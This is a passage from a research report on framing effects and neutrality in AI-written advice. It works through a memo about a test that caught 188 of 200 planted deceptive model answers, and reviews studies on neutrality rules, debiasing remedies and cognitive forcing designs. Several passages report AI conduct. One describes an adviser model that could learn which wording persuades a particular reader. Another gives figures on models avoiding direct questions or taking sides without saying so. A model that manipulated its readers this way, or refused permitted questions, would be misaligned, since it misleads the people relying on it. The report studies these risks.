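Many behavioral scientists think it is impossible to word advice so that it favors no conclusion. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who coined the term "choice architecture" in their 2008 book *Nudge*, argue that anyone who presents a choice has to arrange it somehow. A memo with two options must put one first. Its writer must also leave out most of what the team knows and decide what to call the things the test counted. Any of these choices could influence the reader.

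A writer can't avoid arranging a text, but it doesn't follow that all arrangements influence readers equally. Suppose 60% of readers would release the model after a memo that lists release first, and 60% would after a memo that lists it second. The writer had to pick an order, but the choice made no difference. If the figures were 70% and 50%, the order would matter a great deal, and only by running an experiment can we find out which case applies.

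The experiments so far suggest that some choices matter much more than others. In Xu and colleagues' search experiment, for example, a summary's content affected readers much more than its position on the page.

### The argument from politics

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) makes a stronger case about politics, where neutrality means not favoring some viewpoints over others. It argues that neutrality rests on values such as tolerance, and that the middle of the political spectrum is also a position. Taking no position favors whichever side is already stronger. A language model's answers also vary from one attempt to the next, so a model that was balanced on average could still lean to one side in a particular answer.

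Only part of this applies to research advice. The finding that a test caught 188 of 200 planted answers is not a political position, and moving the figure halfway toward what a skeptic expected wouldn't make a memo more neutral. But the point about taking no position does apply. If a laboratory will release a model on Friday unless somebody objects, a memo that takes no position leaves that plan in place.

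Fisher and colleagues take from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that neutrality is a matter of degree, and propose eight ways for developers to approximate it. For a single question, a model can refuse to answer, offer related information instead, present all reasonable viewpoints, or take a side and label the answer as biased. A system as a whole can treat all users alike, reflect each user's own views, or come with a public account of its biases. The eighth approach is to have many systems with different leanings, so that people can compare them.

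Refusing to answer favors nobody but leaves the researcher without advice. Presenting all reasonable viewpoints requires somebody to decide which ones are reasonable, and can make a weak position look as credible as a strong one. Reflecting the user's views would be a poor rule for research advice, since it would mean writing memo A for the hopeful researcher and memo B for her doubtful colleague.

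A model can influence readers even by changing the subject. For example, a model asked what share of a budget should go to schools could reply that the current share is 30%. Fisher and colleagues point out that people may take this as an endorsement of 30%. The figure could also anchor people who don't see it as an endorsement.

### Four layers of a memo

Rewriting memos A and B shows which parts of a text can be made more neutral. Memo A stressed the 94% and recommended moving to the next stage, while memo B stressed the 12 misses and made no recommendation.

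Equivalent wording is the easiest part of framing to fix, because the writer can give both versions, as in "the test caught 188 of the 200 planted answers (94%) and missed 12 (6%)". Giving both removes a hint, since "caught" alone might have suggested that this test beats most others. A writer who knows how other tests did should therefore include those results in the memo. The sentence also can't include every equivalent, such as "missed about 1 in 17", and one half has to come first.

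An AI can list the options in random order. Suppose listing an option first raises its support from 50% to 55%. With a fixed order, the same option gets that advantage with every reader. If 100 researchers each get a random order, the advantage cancels out on average. But a single decision-maker still has a 55% chance of picking whichever option came first. Randomizing also works only for items that make sense in any order. In a memo, for example, the explanation of a test has to come before its result.

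The AI system can leave out its recommendation, but the reader may then lose useful advice. If the system has good reason to think that the test misses the most dangerous answers, it should at least give that reason. The laboratory can also require an active choice, which removes the default of releasing the model on Friday. But this still favors anyone who wanted to improve the test first, because the model stays unreleased until someone chooses.

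Selecting facts neutrally is harder, because there is no second version to set beside the first. Suppose the test also wrongly flagged 50 honest answers. The test flagged 94% of the deceptive answers, and 79% of the answers it flagged (188 of 238) were deceptive. Both figures are accurate. A memo could give both, but there would always be another figure to consider, such as the test's record on a particular topic.

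Categories raise the same problem, because people tend to spread money or probability evenly across whatever categories they see. Suppose a memo lists two causes of a model's false answers, deception and honest error, and a reader has to estimate what share come from deception. If she spread her estimate evenly, she would answer 50%. If the memo split honest error into outdated facts, misread questions and arithmetic slips, she would answer 25%. Real readers lean toward an even split but don't follow it exactly. No number of categories is neutral, so the most a writer can do is explain the choice of categories.

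A memo C that makes all these changes might read:

> The test caught 188 of the 200 deceptive answers that the team planted (94%) and missed 12 (6%). It also flagged 50 honest answers. An answer counted as deceptive only if it included a false statement that the model knew to be false, so misleading but true statements did not count. This memo reports every measure in the plan that the team wrote before the test. The plan did not cover deception that nobody planted. You can choose to improve the test first or move to the next stage. These options are in random order, and neither will begin until you choose.

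| Layer | What memo C does | What still leans |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent wording | Gives both catches and misses | The catches come first |
| Order | Randomizes the next steps | This reader sees "improve the test first" at the top |
| Recommendation | Makes none and waits for a choice | Waiting delays the release |
| Facts and categories | States a definition and a rule for including results | The team chose the definition and the plan, and the memo offers only two next steps |

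The last row matters most. The memo doesn't mention abandoning the test or releasing the model to a few users, and a reader may not think of either. The definition also excludes misleading true statements, which would include most of the framing described in this report. Memo C at least states that exclusion, so she can object to it. But memo C is much longer than memo A, and someone who reads it in a hurry may remember only the 94%.

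### Can a description be free of values?

Memo C mostly describes, but Zeiser (2024) argues in *Owning Decisions* that a description doesn't leave every value judgment to the reader. One of his examples is a medical AI system that labels a mole "potentially cancerous". The doctor can still choose to remove the mole, watch it or leave it alone. But the system's designers had to decide what it should look for, which patients' data to use and how to organize them, and those decisions reflect values too.

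Philosophers of science have made a related point about evidence, which is that the amount to demand before accepting a claim depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose an AI adviser calls a model "deceptive" when that label has the lower expected cost. If wrongly clearing a deceptive model is *k* times as bad as wrongly accusing an honest one, and the model is deceptive with probability *p*, the adviser should use the label when

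*kp* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 1 / (*k* + 1).

If clearing a deceptive model is as bad as failing an honest one, the threshold for failing a model is a 50% chance that it is deceptive. If clearing a deceptive model is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. A model with a 5% chance of being deceptive would pass at the 10% threshold and fail at 1%. The verdicts differ only because of a judgment about how bad each mistake is, though both read as descriptions of the model.

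The adviser can avoid that judgment by reporting the 5% and letting the researcher apply her own threshold. The estimate still depends on other judgments, such as which kinds of deception count and how long to search before reporting no sign of any.

Zeiser's main concern is whose decision it is when someone follows a system's advice. He describes a recruiter whose software ranks candidates by weighing experience against diversity, but she can't see how it weighs them. If she follows the ranking, her choice reflects values she never endorsed, even if the ranking contains no factual error. He suggests showing users a system's values so that they can accept or reject them, or letting users adjust the system to their own values. An AI adviser could do the second by asking the researcher for *k* before it labels anything.

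He concedes that people adopt other people's value judgments whenever they rely on a scientific study, and that owning a decision is a matter of degree. It also doesn't follow that descriptions influence people as much as recommendations do. In the hotline experiment, both the flags and the recommendations depended on somebody's idea of what counts as a violence risk, but people followed the biased model's flags much less than its recommendations.

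### Models and Wikipedia's neutrality rule

An AI system could also try to write neutrally by following a written rule. Wikipedia's "neutral point of view" policy is one of the best known. Among other things, editors should avoid stating opinions as facts, prefer nonjudgmental language and indicate how prominent opposing views are. In *Seeing Like an AI*, Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2024) tested how well language models apply the policy's guidance on language.

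In one study, three language models classified 300 Wikipedia passages as biased or neutral. Editors had flagged half of the passages as biased, and the other half were the editors' corrected versions. The best combination of model and instructions classified about 63% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Giving the models the full text of Wikipedia's neutrality policy made no significant difference.

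The models also disagreed about what neutral text looks like. Without examples to learn from, GPT-3.5 labeled 83% of the passages biased, while a Mistral model tended to label them neutral. The models seemed to judge bias by loaded words. One passage reported that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a hypocrite, and models flagged it as biased even though it only described the advertisement. A checker that does the same would probably approve "the test detects deception", which contains no loaded words but leaves out the 12 misses.

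Even a perfect judge might not have scored 100%, since the editors' corrections are not always neutral. In one article, an editor changed a statement that a herbal medicine clinic "can treat" certain conditions to say that it "treats" them, which is if anything more confident.

GPT-4 rewrote the same sentence in two ways, as "claims to treat" and "provides services". These two versions and the editor's make different claims about whether the medicine works, so the rewriting changed the meaning as well as the tone. Cheng and colleagues had a similar problem when their neutral restatements weakened a diagnosis. In a memo, changing "caught 188" to "claims to have caught 188" would cast doubt on something the team had counted.

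Across 200 biased passages, GPT-4 removed 79% of the words that Wikipedia's editors had removed. But the editors had removed only 37% of the words that GPT-4 did, and GPT-4 added more words than it removed. Telling it to change only what was necessary helped in part. In its best condition, 47% of the words it removed were ones the editors had removed, but it then removed only 67% of the editors' words. These models are now old, and newer ones may follow the rule more closely.

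### Developers' rules and measurements

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) forbids a model to steer users "in pursuit of an agenda of its own", and it counts selective emphasis and leaving out viewpoints as steering. Most of the framing that audits have found might not break this rule, because nobody has shown that a model has an agenda when it makes a review sound worse.

On topics with several perspectives, OpenAI wants its models to present the strongest arguments for each position and give each one attention in proportion to how widely it is accepted and how strong the evidence for it is. These two measures can conflict in alignment research. A new method may have good results but few supporters, and the rule doesn't specify how much attention it should get.

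OpenAI also wants models to inform people about legal, medical and financial matters without giving definitive advice that a licensed professional should give. This distinction is hard to maintain. In OpenAI's example of a good answer to someone who asks whether to buy a stock, the model declines to give direct advice but effectively suggests an alternative by noting that broad index funds usually serve most people's goals better.

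OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes objectivity as a default that only explicit instructions can override. The company also promises not to intentionally compromise objectivity through its own background instructions in products such as ChatGPT. A person who asks for a slanted answer therefore knows it is slanted, but other readers may not. If a researcher asks for "the case for releasing this week" and forwards only the answer, her colleague may take it for a balanced summary.

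OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow these rules. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) announced tests to measure how well they do. In an example run in the documentation, *Model Spec Evals*, a language model graded the answers of GPT-4o mini, a small older model, and found that it followed the rules in the section on seeking the truth 66.7% of the time. That section covers more than objectivity, so the figure doesn't measure even-handedness alone, and it can't be used to judge OpenAI's current models.

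Fisher and colleagues measured political balance more directly, in four models that their developers have since replaced. On questions of political opinion, GPT-4o presented several viewpoints in 99.3% of its answers. DeepSeek's R1 took a side without acknowledging it in 20.8% of answers, and Meta's Llama 3.3 did so in 8.1%.

Fisher and colleagues also asked about rights in the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, where they wanted a direct answer. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints in 68.8% of cases and avoided the question in 16.7%. GPT-4o answered directly 64.6% of the time. Fisher and colleagues attribute Claude's caution to Anthropic's training methods, which include training on written principles, but they didn't test that explanation.

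The same balanced answer therefore counted as a success on one set of questions and a failure on the other. Fisher and colleagues had to decide which questions have two reasonable sides, and they describe those decisions as subjective. OpenAI similarly says its models should normally take no stance on moral questions such as euthanasia, but should state clearly that slavery is wrong. An alignment adviser would also need a list of questions that have two reasonable sides, and researchers would disagree about what belongs on it. For example, some would want to hear both sides on whether honesty in tests predicts honesty elsewhere, while others would consider the answer obvious.

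Another weakness of the scores is that GPT-4o labeled all the answers, including its own. When two people checked 15 answers from each set, the agreement rate was 75%.

### Three tests of neutrality

The easiest way to find out whether a text is neutral is to ask people. Ashkinaze and colleagues showed 147 Americans pairs of rewrites, one by GPT-4 and one by a Wikipedia editor, without revealing which was which. The participants chose GPT-4's version as more neutral about 70% of the time. The editors, who know Wikipedia's neutrality policy best, had made far fewer changes than GPT-4.

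The raters may have been right in some cases, since GPT-4 sometimes removed loaded words that the editors had left in. But the raters also found its versions more fluent, and they may have mistaken fluency for neutrality. Raters also have trouble noticing what a text leaves out. In the experiment by Khatiwada and colleagues, people found one-sided news stories no more imbalanced than balanced ones. Raters could therefore judge a memo neutral even if it never mentioned the 12 misses.

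People on opposite sides are better placed to notice an omission. A laboratory could ask two researchers to approve the same memo, one who wants to release the model and one who wants to wait. Each has a reason to look for missing facts that would help her side. Wikipedia works somewhat like this, and the process is slow. Ashkinaze and colleagues cite a study of its article on clean coal technology, whose editors rewrote 39 facts 142 times over three years.

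This test misses assumptions that both sides share. Both researchers might accept a definition of deception that leaves out misleading true statements. Either could also reject an accurate memo because it hurts her case. If the deception test had caught only 40 of the 200 answers, its inventor might object to any fair summary, and requiring both sides to agree would then push the writer toward false balance.

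The remaining test is to reword the text and see whether readers' decisions change. This matches the definition of a framing effect most closely and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the text, but it requires many readers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 65% in the share who would release the model, a laboratory needs nearly 1,500 people per version. If it showed each of two memos to 20 researchers and found no difference, it would have learned very little.

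Averages can also hide changes that cancel out. If a new wording persuades ten people to release the model and ten others to wait, the totals stay the same. A change in decisions doesn't always mean the text is at fault, because readers may have drawn a reasonable inference from the writer's choice of words.

Even with enough readers, the rewording test checks only what differs between the versions. If every version leaves out the 50 honest answers that the test flagged, readers may make the same decision each time, and the memo will pass. Of the three tests, approval by opposed researchers is the most likely to catch that omission, so a laboratory that wants to check both wording and selection of facts would need at least two of them.

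## What reduces framing and default effects?

A team that can't make a memo fully neutral can still try to weaken the influence of its wording. It can change the text, for example by telling the model to avoid slant, or change how people use it, for example by asking readers to record a judgment before they see any advice. The evidence is better for changing how people use advice, although the benefit depends on how often the adviser is wrong.

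### Instructions and filters for the model

In their audit of product reviews and news interviews, Alessa and colleagues also tested 18 remedies, three for factual errors about the news and 15 for summaries. Some of the summary remedies added instructions to the prompt, some split up or reordered the source, and some changed how the model chose each word. The paper's first version gives results for all 15 on three small models and both types of text, for a total of 90 comparisons with ordinary summaries.

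The rate of framing changes fell in only 27 of the 90 comparisons, and 15 of those came from one model, Phi-3-mini, summarizing product reviews. The table shows how often the framing of reviews changed with each of five of the remedies.

| Remedy | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Phi-3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5% | 14.9% | 34.5% |
| Tell the model to avoid framing bias | 15.2% | 24.0% | 25.5% |
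| Make negative words less likely | 13.6% | 18.9% | 25.0% |
| Summarize each third of the text separately | 15.1% | 20.7% | 22.6% |
| Keep the wording at a steady level of unpredictability | 13.8% | 20.0% | 33.2% |
| Shuffle the sentences first | 21.2% | 26.6% | 28.2% |

Phi-3-mini started with by far the highest rate, so it had the most room to improve. Every remedy made Llama-3.2-3B worse on reviews. Telling the models to avoid framing bias lowered the rate for all three on news interviews, but only by about one percentage point.

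Alessa and colleagues report that the most effective remedy for framing is to make negative words less likely. For Llama-3-8B, this prevented nine framing changes per 1,000 reviews, which could easily be chance. It would also be a poor choice for safety research, because discouraging words like "missed" and "failed" would push every memo toward memo A.

The results for early text look even worse, but the measure may be flawed. Eleven of the 15 remedies were meant to stop summaries from favoring the beginning of a text, yet the share of summaries that favored it rose in 89 of the 90 comparisons. When Llama-3-8B received a review's sentences in random order, with no indication of which had come first, 11.5% of its summaries counted as favoring the beginning, compared with 7.0% without shuffling. If the researchers compared these summaries with the original order, as their definition implies,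 this is probably because customers tend to put their main point first.

Asking the model to label its confidence as high or low was the most successful remedy for factual errors. The researchers gave models true news items and false versions of them, and counted how often a model judged both correctly. For news published after the models were trained, labeling raised this rate from 8% to 29% for Phi-3-mini and from 15% to 23% for Llama-3.2-3B, but lowered it from 21% to 19% for Llama-3-8B. Llama-3-8B labeled at least 98% of its answers as high confidence, so a reader would learn almost nothing from the label.

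The published version of the paper covers more models, but Alessa and colleagues still report testing the remedies on only three model families. Current models may be much better at following an instruction to stay neutral. A team would have to check this on its own model, preferably with a measure that also detects omissions and changes of scope.

### Both wordings and both sides

Stating both the gain and the loss, as memo C does, adds only a few words. Doing so removed the framing effect in Kühberger's version of the disease problem, although that result may not fully apply to a test's success rate.

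Tim Miller's 2023 proposal for "evaluative AI" extends the idea from facts to arguments. The system gives reasons for and against each option and lets the person decide. This should help with one-sided selection, which seems to influence readers more than the choice between equivalent wordings does. But someone still has to choose the reasons, and there is still a risk of false balance.

Yamamoto (2024), in *Suggestive answers strategy in human-chatbot interaction*, tested something similar in an online experiment in Japan. The 300 participants used a chatbot to form opinions on debate topics such as a carbon tax and charging for ambulances. One version of the chatbot only answered questions. Another added short summaries of a supporter's and an opponent's views. A third mentioned that supporters and opponents existed but explained their views only if the user asked.

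People who got only the hint asked more questions and spent longer on the task than users of the other two versions. They also wrote longer opinions that covered more perspectives than people who used the plain chatbot did. Adding the summaries of both sides made little difference to how much effort people put in. The hint may have worked because it left people curious, whereas the summaries seemed to complete the answer.

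Yamamoto measured effort and range of views, so the experiment doesn't show whether either version made people harder to sway. Hints are also risky in research advice. A busy reader who is told only that "some researchers would worry about the misses" may never ask why, and will then know less than if the memo had explained.

### Judging first, waiting and asking for advice

A cognitive forcing function is a design that makes people think when they are making a decision. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) reported the best-known test of such designs with AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

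Some participants had no AI. Others immediately saw its suggestion with an explanation, in some cases along with its level of confidence. The remaining participants used one of three forcing designs:

- They made their own choice first, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
- They waited 30 seconds before the suggestion appeared.
- They saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

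The table shows how people did at picking the ingredient to replace, with the three forcing designs combined.

| | No AI | Immediate suggestion | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs only partly helped people resist bad suggestions. When the AI was wrong, people with a forcing design still did much worse than people who saw no suggestion. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show that judging first works better than a pause. In the pension experiment, people also chose first, but over a third of the difference between the two recommendations still carried over into their final choices.

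The forcing designs had almost no effect on overall accuracy, which suggests that they also reduced the use of good advice. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions. From the figures in the table, people must have been right about 72% of the time when the AI was right and its suggestion appeared immediately, and about 67% of the time with a forcing design. Forcing therefore gained 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lost about 5 when it was right. If an AI is wrong with probability *e*, the net change in accuracy is

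19*e* − 5(1 − *e*) percentage points.

Forcing raises accuracy only when the adviser's error rate, *e*, is above about 21%. With an adviser that is wrong 5% of the time, it would lower accuracy by nearly 4 points. It would still be worthwhile at that error rate if a mistake from following bad advice did more than five times as much harm as one from ignoring good advice. Following bad advice could do more harm when, for example, a false reassurance leads a team to release a deceptive model. These figures are rough, because the 5-point loss could be due to chance and people may treat a more accurate adviser differently.

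People rated the forcing designs as more complex than immediate suggestions (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also trusted and liked the forcing designs slightly less, but neither difference was significant.

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing mainly helped people who enjoy hard thinking, as many researchers presumably do. That is true of the full task, which included choosing the best replacement. But when the AI was wrong, people who enjoy hard thinking improved from 8% to 29% at picking the ingredient to replace, and the others improved almost as much, from 9% to 26%.

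The experiment measured resistance to wrong suggestions, and every participant who saw a suggestion read similar wording. It is reasonable to infer that someone who has already thought about a question will also be harder to sway with wording, but the experiment did not test this. A pause alone may not be enough, since waiting did not protect the philosophers from framing.

### Questions about the advice

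Considering the opposite means looking for reasons why one's answer might be wrong. In the dice experiment, a high number brought arguments against the defendant to mind, so deliberately looking for arguments on her side might offset this. Considering the opposite is also more specific than a general warning about bias, which did not help people who wrote with a slanted assistant.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested related questions, with unclear results. In the experiment, 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. One group answered questions about the assumptions behind each plan, another considered what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a control group did neither.

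According to the abstract, the questions about assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance". People in that group accepted the fewest faulty plans, but they differed significantly only from the group that considered a changed step, which accepted the most. No group differed significantly from the control group. The questions about a changed step may have made people more accepting, yet participants rated them as more helpful, so a team shouldn't choose a remedy by asking which one its members like.

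A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants, contradicts the simple comparison. In it, people who answered questions about assumptions were significantly less accurate than the control group. The analysis also implies, surprisingly, that more open-minded thinkers were less accurate. The researchers may have accidentally predicted mistakes instead of correct answers, which would explain both results. If so, the questions about assumptions did help. The published results don't settle whether they did.

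Ghosh and colleagues also say the meal experiment showed that it helps to ask people why an AI's suggestion might be wrong. None of its three forcing designs included that question, so the experiment isn't evidence for considering the opposite.

### Advisers that hold back

The adviser could also choose when to give advice. *The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2024) describes an approach in which an expert first makes a decision alone, and the AI system then advises only if the expected benefit outweighs the burden of interrupting. Experts spend time working out why a system disagrees with them, and hospitals have abandoned some diagnostic tools partly for this reason.

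A simplified version of the rule shows how it works. Suppose a decision has two options and the adviser disagrees with the researcher, so exactly one of them is right. Let *q* be the probability that the adviser is right, *a* the probability that she accepts its advice, *V* the value of a right decision over a wrong one, and *c* the cost of dealing with the disagreement. If she switches, her chance of being right goes from 1 − *q* to *q*. The expected value of showing the advice is therefore

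*a*(2*q* − 1)*V* − *c*.

Suppose the right decision saves 20 hours of work, she accepts half of all advice, and each disagreement takes an hour to resolve. Advice with an 80% chance of being right then saves 5 hours on average. Advice with a 53% chance loses about 24 minutes on average, so the adviser shouldn't give it.

Wolczynski and colleagues tested their method with real data but simulated experts. They report that selective advisers added more value than other designs and were better at avoiding harm. Real researchers may respond differently, particularly when the adviser stays silent. They might assume it agrees with them when it disagrees but isn't confident enough to say so.

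The method also needs records of which past decisions were right, which alignment teams often don't have. It could also encourage persuasive framing, because the adviser learns when a particular person accepts advice, and the framework favors advice that is "inherently convincing" as well as accurate. Its designers use honest confidence figures to make advice convincing, but a language model with the same goal could learn which wording persuades that person.

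### A procedure for the 188-of-200 memo

The researcher with the deception test could combine several of these remedies. She would write down an estimate and a provisional decision at each step to see what changed her mind.

| Step | What the researcher does | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Estimates what share of unplanted deceptive answers the test would catch, before opening the memo | The meal experiment tested judging first, but its results don't separate it from the other forcing designs |
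| 2 | Reads the counts: 188 of 200 planted answers caught, 12 missed, 50 honest answers flagged | Inference |
| 3 | Reads "detects 94%" and "missed 12 deceptive answers", in random order | Giving both the gain and the loss removed the effect in one version of the disease problem, but reading them after the counts is untested |
| 4 | Asks for the recommendation and the reasons for it | The meal experiment tested advice on request, but putting it after the facts and both wordings is an inference |

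Suppose her estimates are 75%, 84%, 88% and 90%. The rise to 84% may be entirely reasonable, because the counts are evidence. The two wordings add no facts, and if she knows that every memo includes both, she can't learn anything from the writer's choice of words. The rise to 88% might therefore be a framing effect, but she might also have simply reconsidered, and we can't tell which from one person's estimates. The rise to 90% may be reasonable if the adviser gave a reason she hadn't considered.

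No study found so far has tested these steps together. The first estimate could become an anchor, and writing down a provisional decision may make her reluctant to abandon it. Recording only the estimate at step 1 might reduce that reluctance.

The procedure also leaves true defaults in place, such as a release that goes ahead on Friday unless somebody objects, so the laboratory would still have to require an active choice.

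If the steps add ten minutes to each memo, a researcher who reads 12 memos a day would spend two extra hours on them. It makes more sense to use the steps only for decisions that are hard to reverse, and for questions on which the adviser is often wrong or its error rate is unknown.

### Testing an adviser on colleagues

A team can measure the effect of wording by randomly giving colleagues one of two versions of the same memo. One version might describe the 188 catches out of 200, and the other the 12 misses out of 200. Someone who won't take part should check that both versions contain the same facts. Colleagues then decide, without discussing the memo, whether they would approve the next stage. Each person must see only one version, so the team can't run this test on people who are following step 3 of the procedure.

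Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the approval rates for the two versions. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed for each version is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

If 50% would approve after one version and 60% after the other, this gives 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 people per version and 770 in all. The number falls if nearly everyone approves. Detecting a difference between 85% and 95% takes about 138 people per version.

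A team of ten has five people per version, so it could reliably detect a difference only if almost everyone approved one version and almost nobody approved the other. The team could repeat the test on many memos and combine the results. At ten judgments per memo and two memos a week, it would take 77 memos and about nine months to collect 770 judgments.

Some colleagues approve more readily than others, and some memos describe better results. This doesn't bias the comparison if the team assigns the wordings at random for every memo and each person sees both kinds of wording equally often. But the effect of wording may also vary between memos. If the true effect has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across memos, the team needs about 108 memos instead of 77. Even then, the result would apply only to those ten people.

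The team can reduce the number of memos it needs by asking for a rating from 0 to 100 as well as a yes or no. A yes-or-no answer doesn't show whether someone was nearly certain or almost undecided. If the ratings follow a bell curve and people approve when their rating is above a fixed threshold, detecting the same effect takes about 245 ratings per version, or 49 memos.

Recording an estimate before reading helps here too. If first and final ratings have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the first rating roughly halves the number of memos needed, to about 25. The team could then finish in about three months, although it would again need more if the effect of wording varies between memos. Colleagues may also guess what the test is about after reading a dozen memos that stress either successes or failures. Mixing in other differences, such as the order of the options, would make the pattern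 harder to spot.
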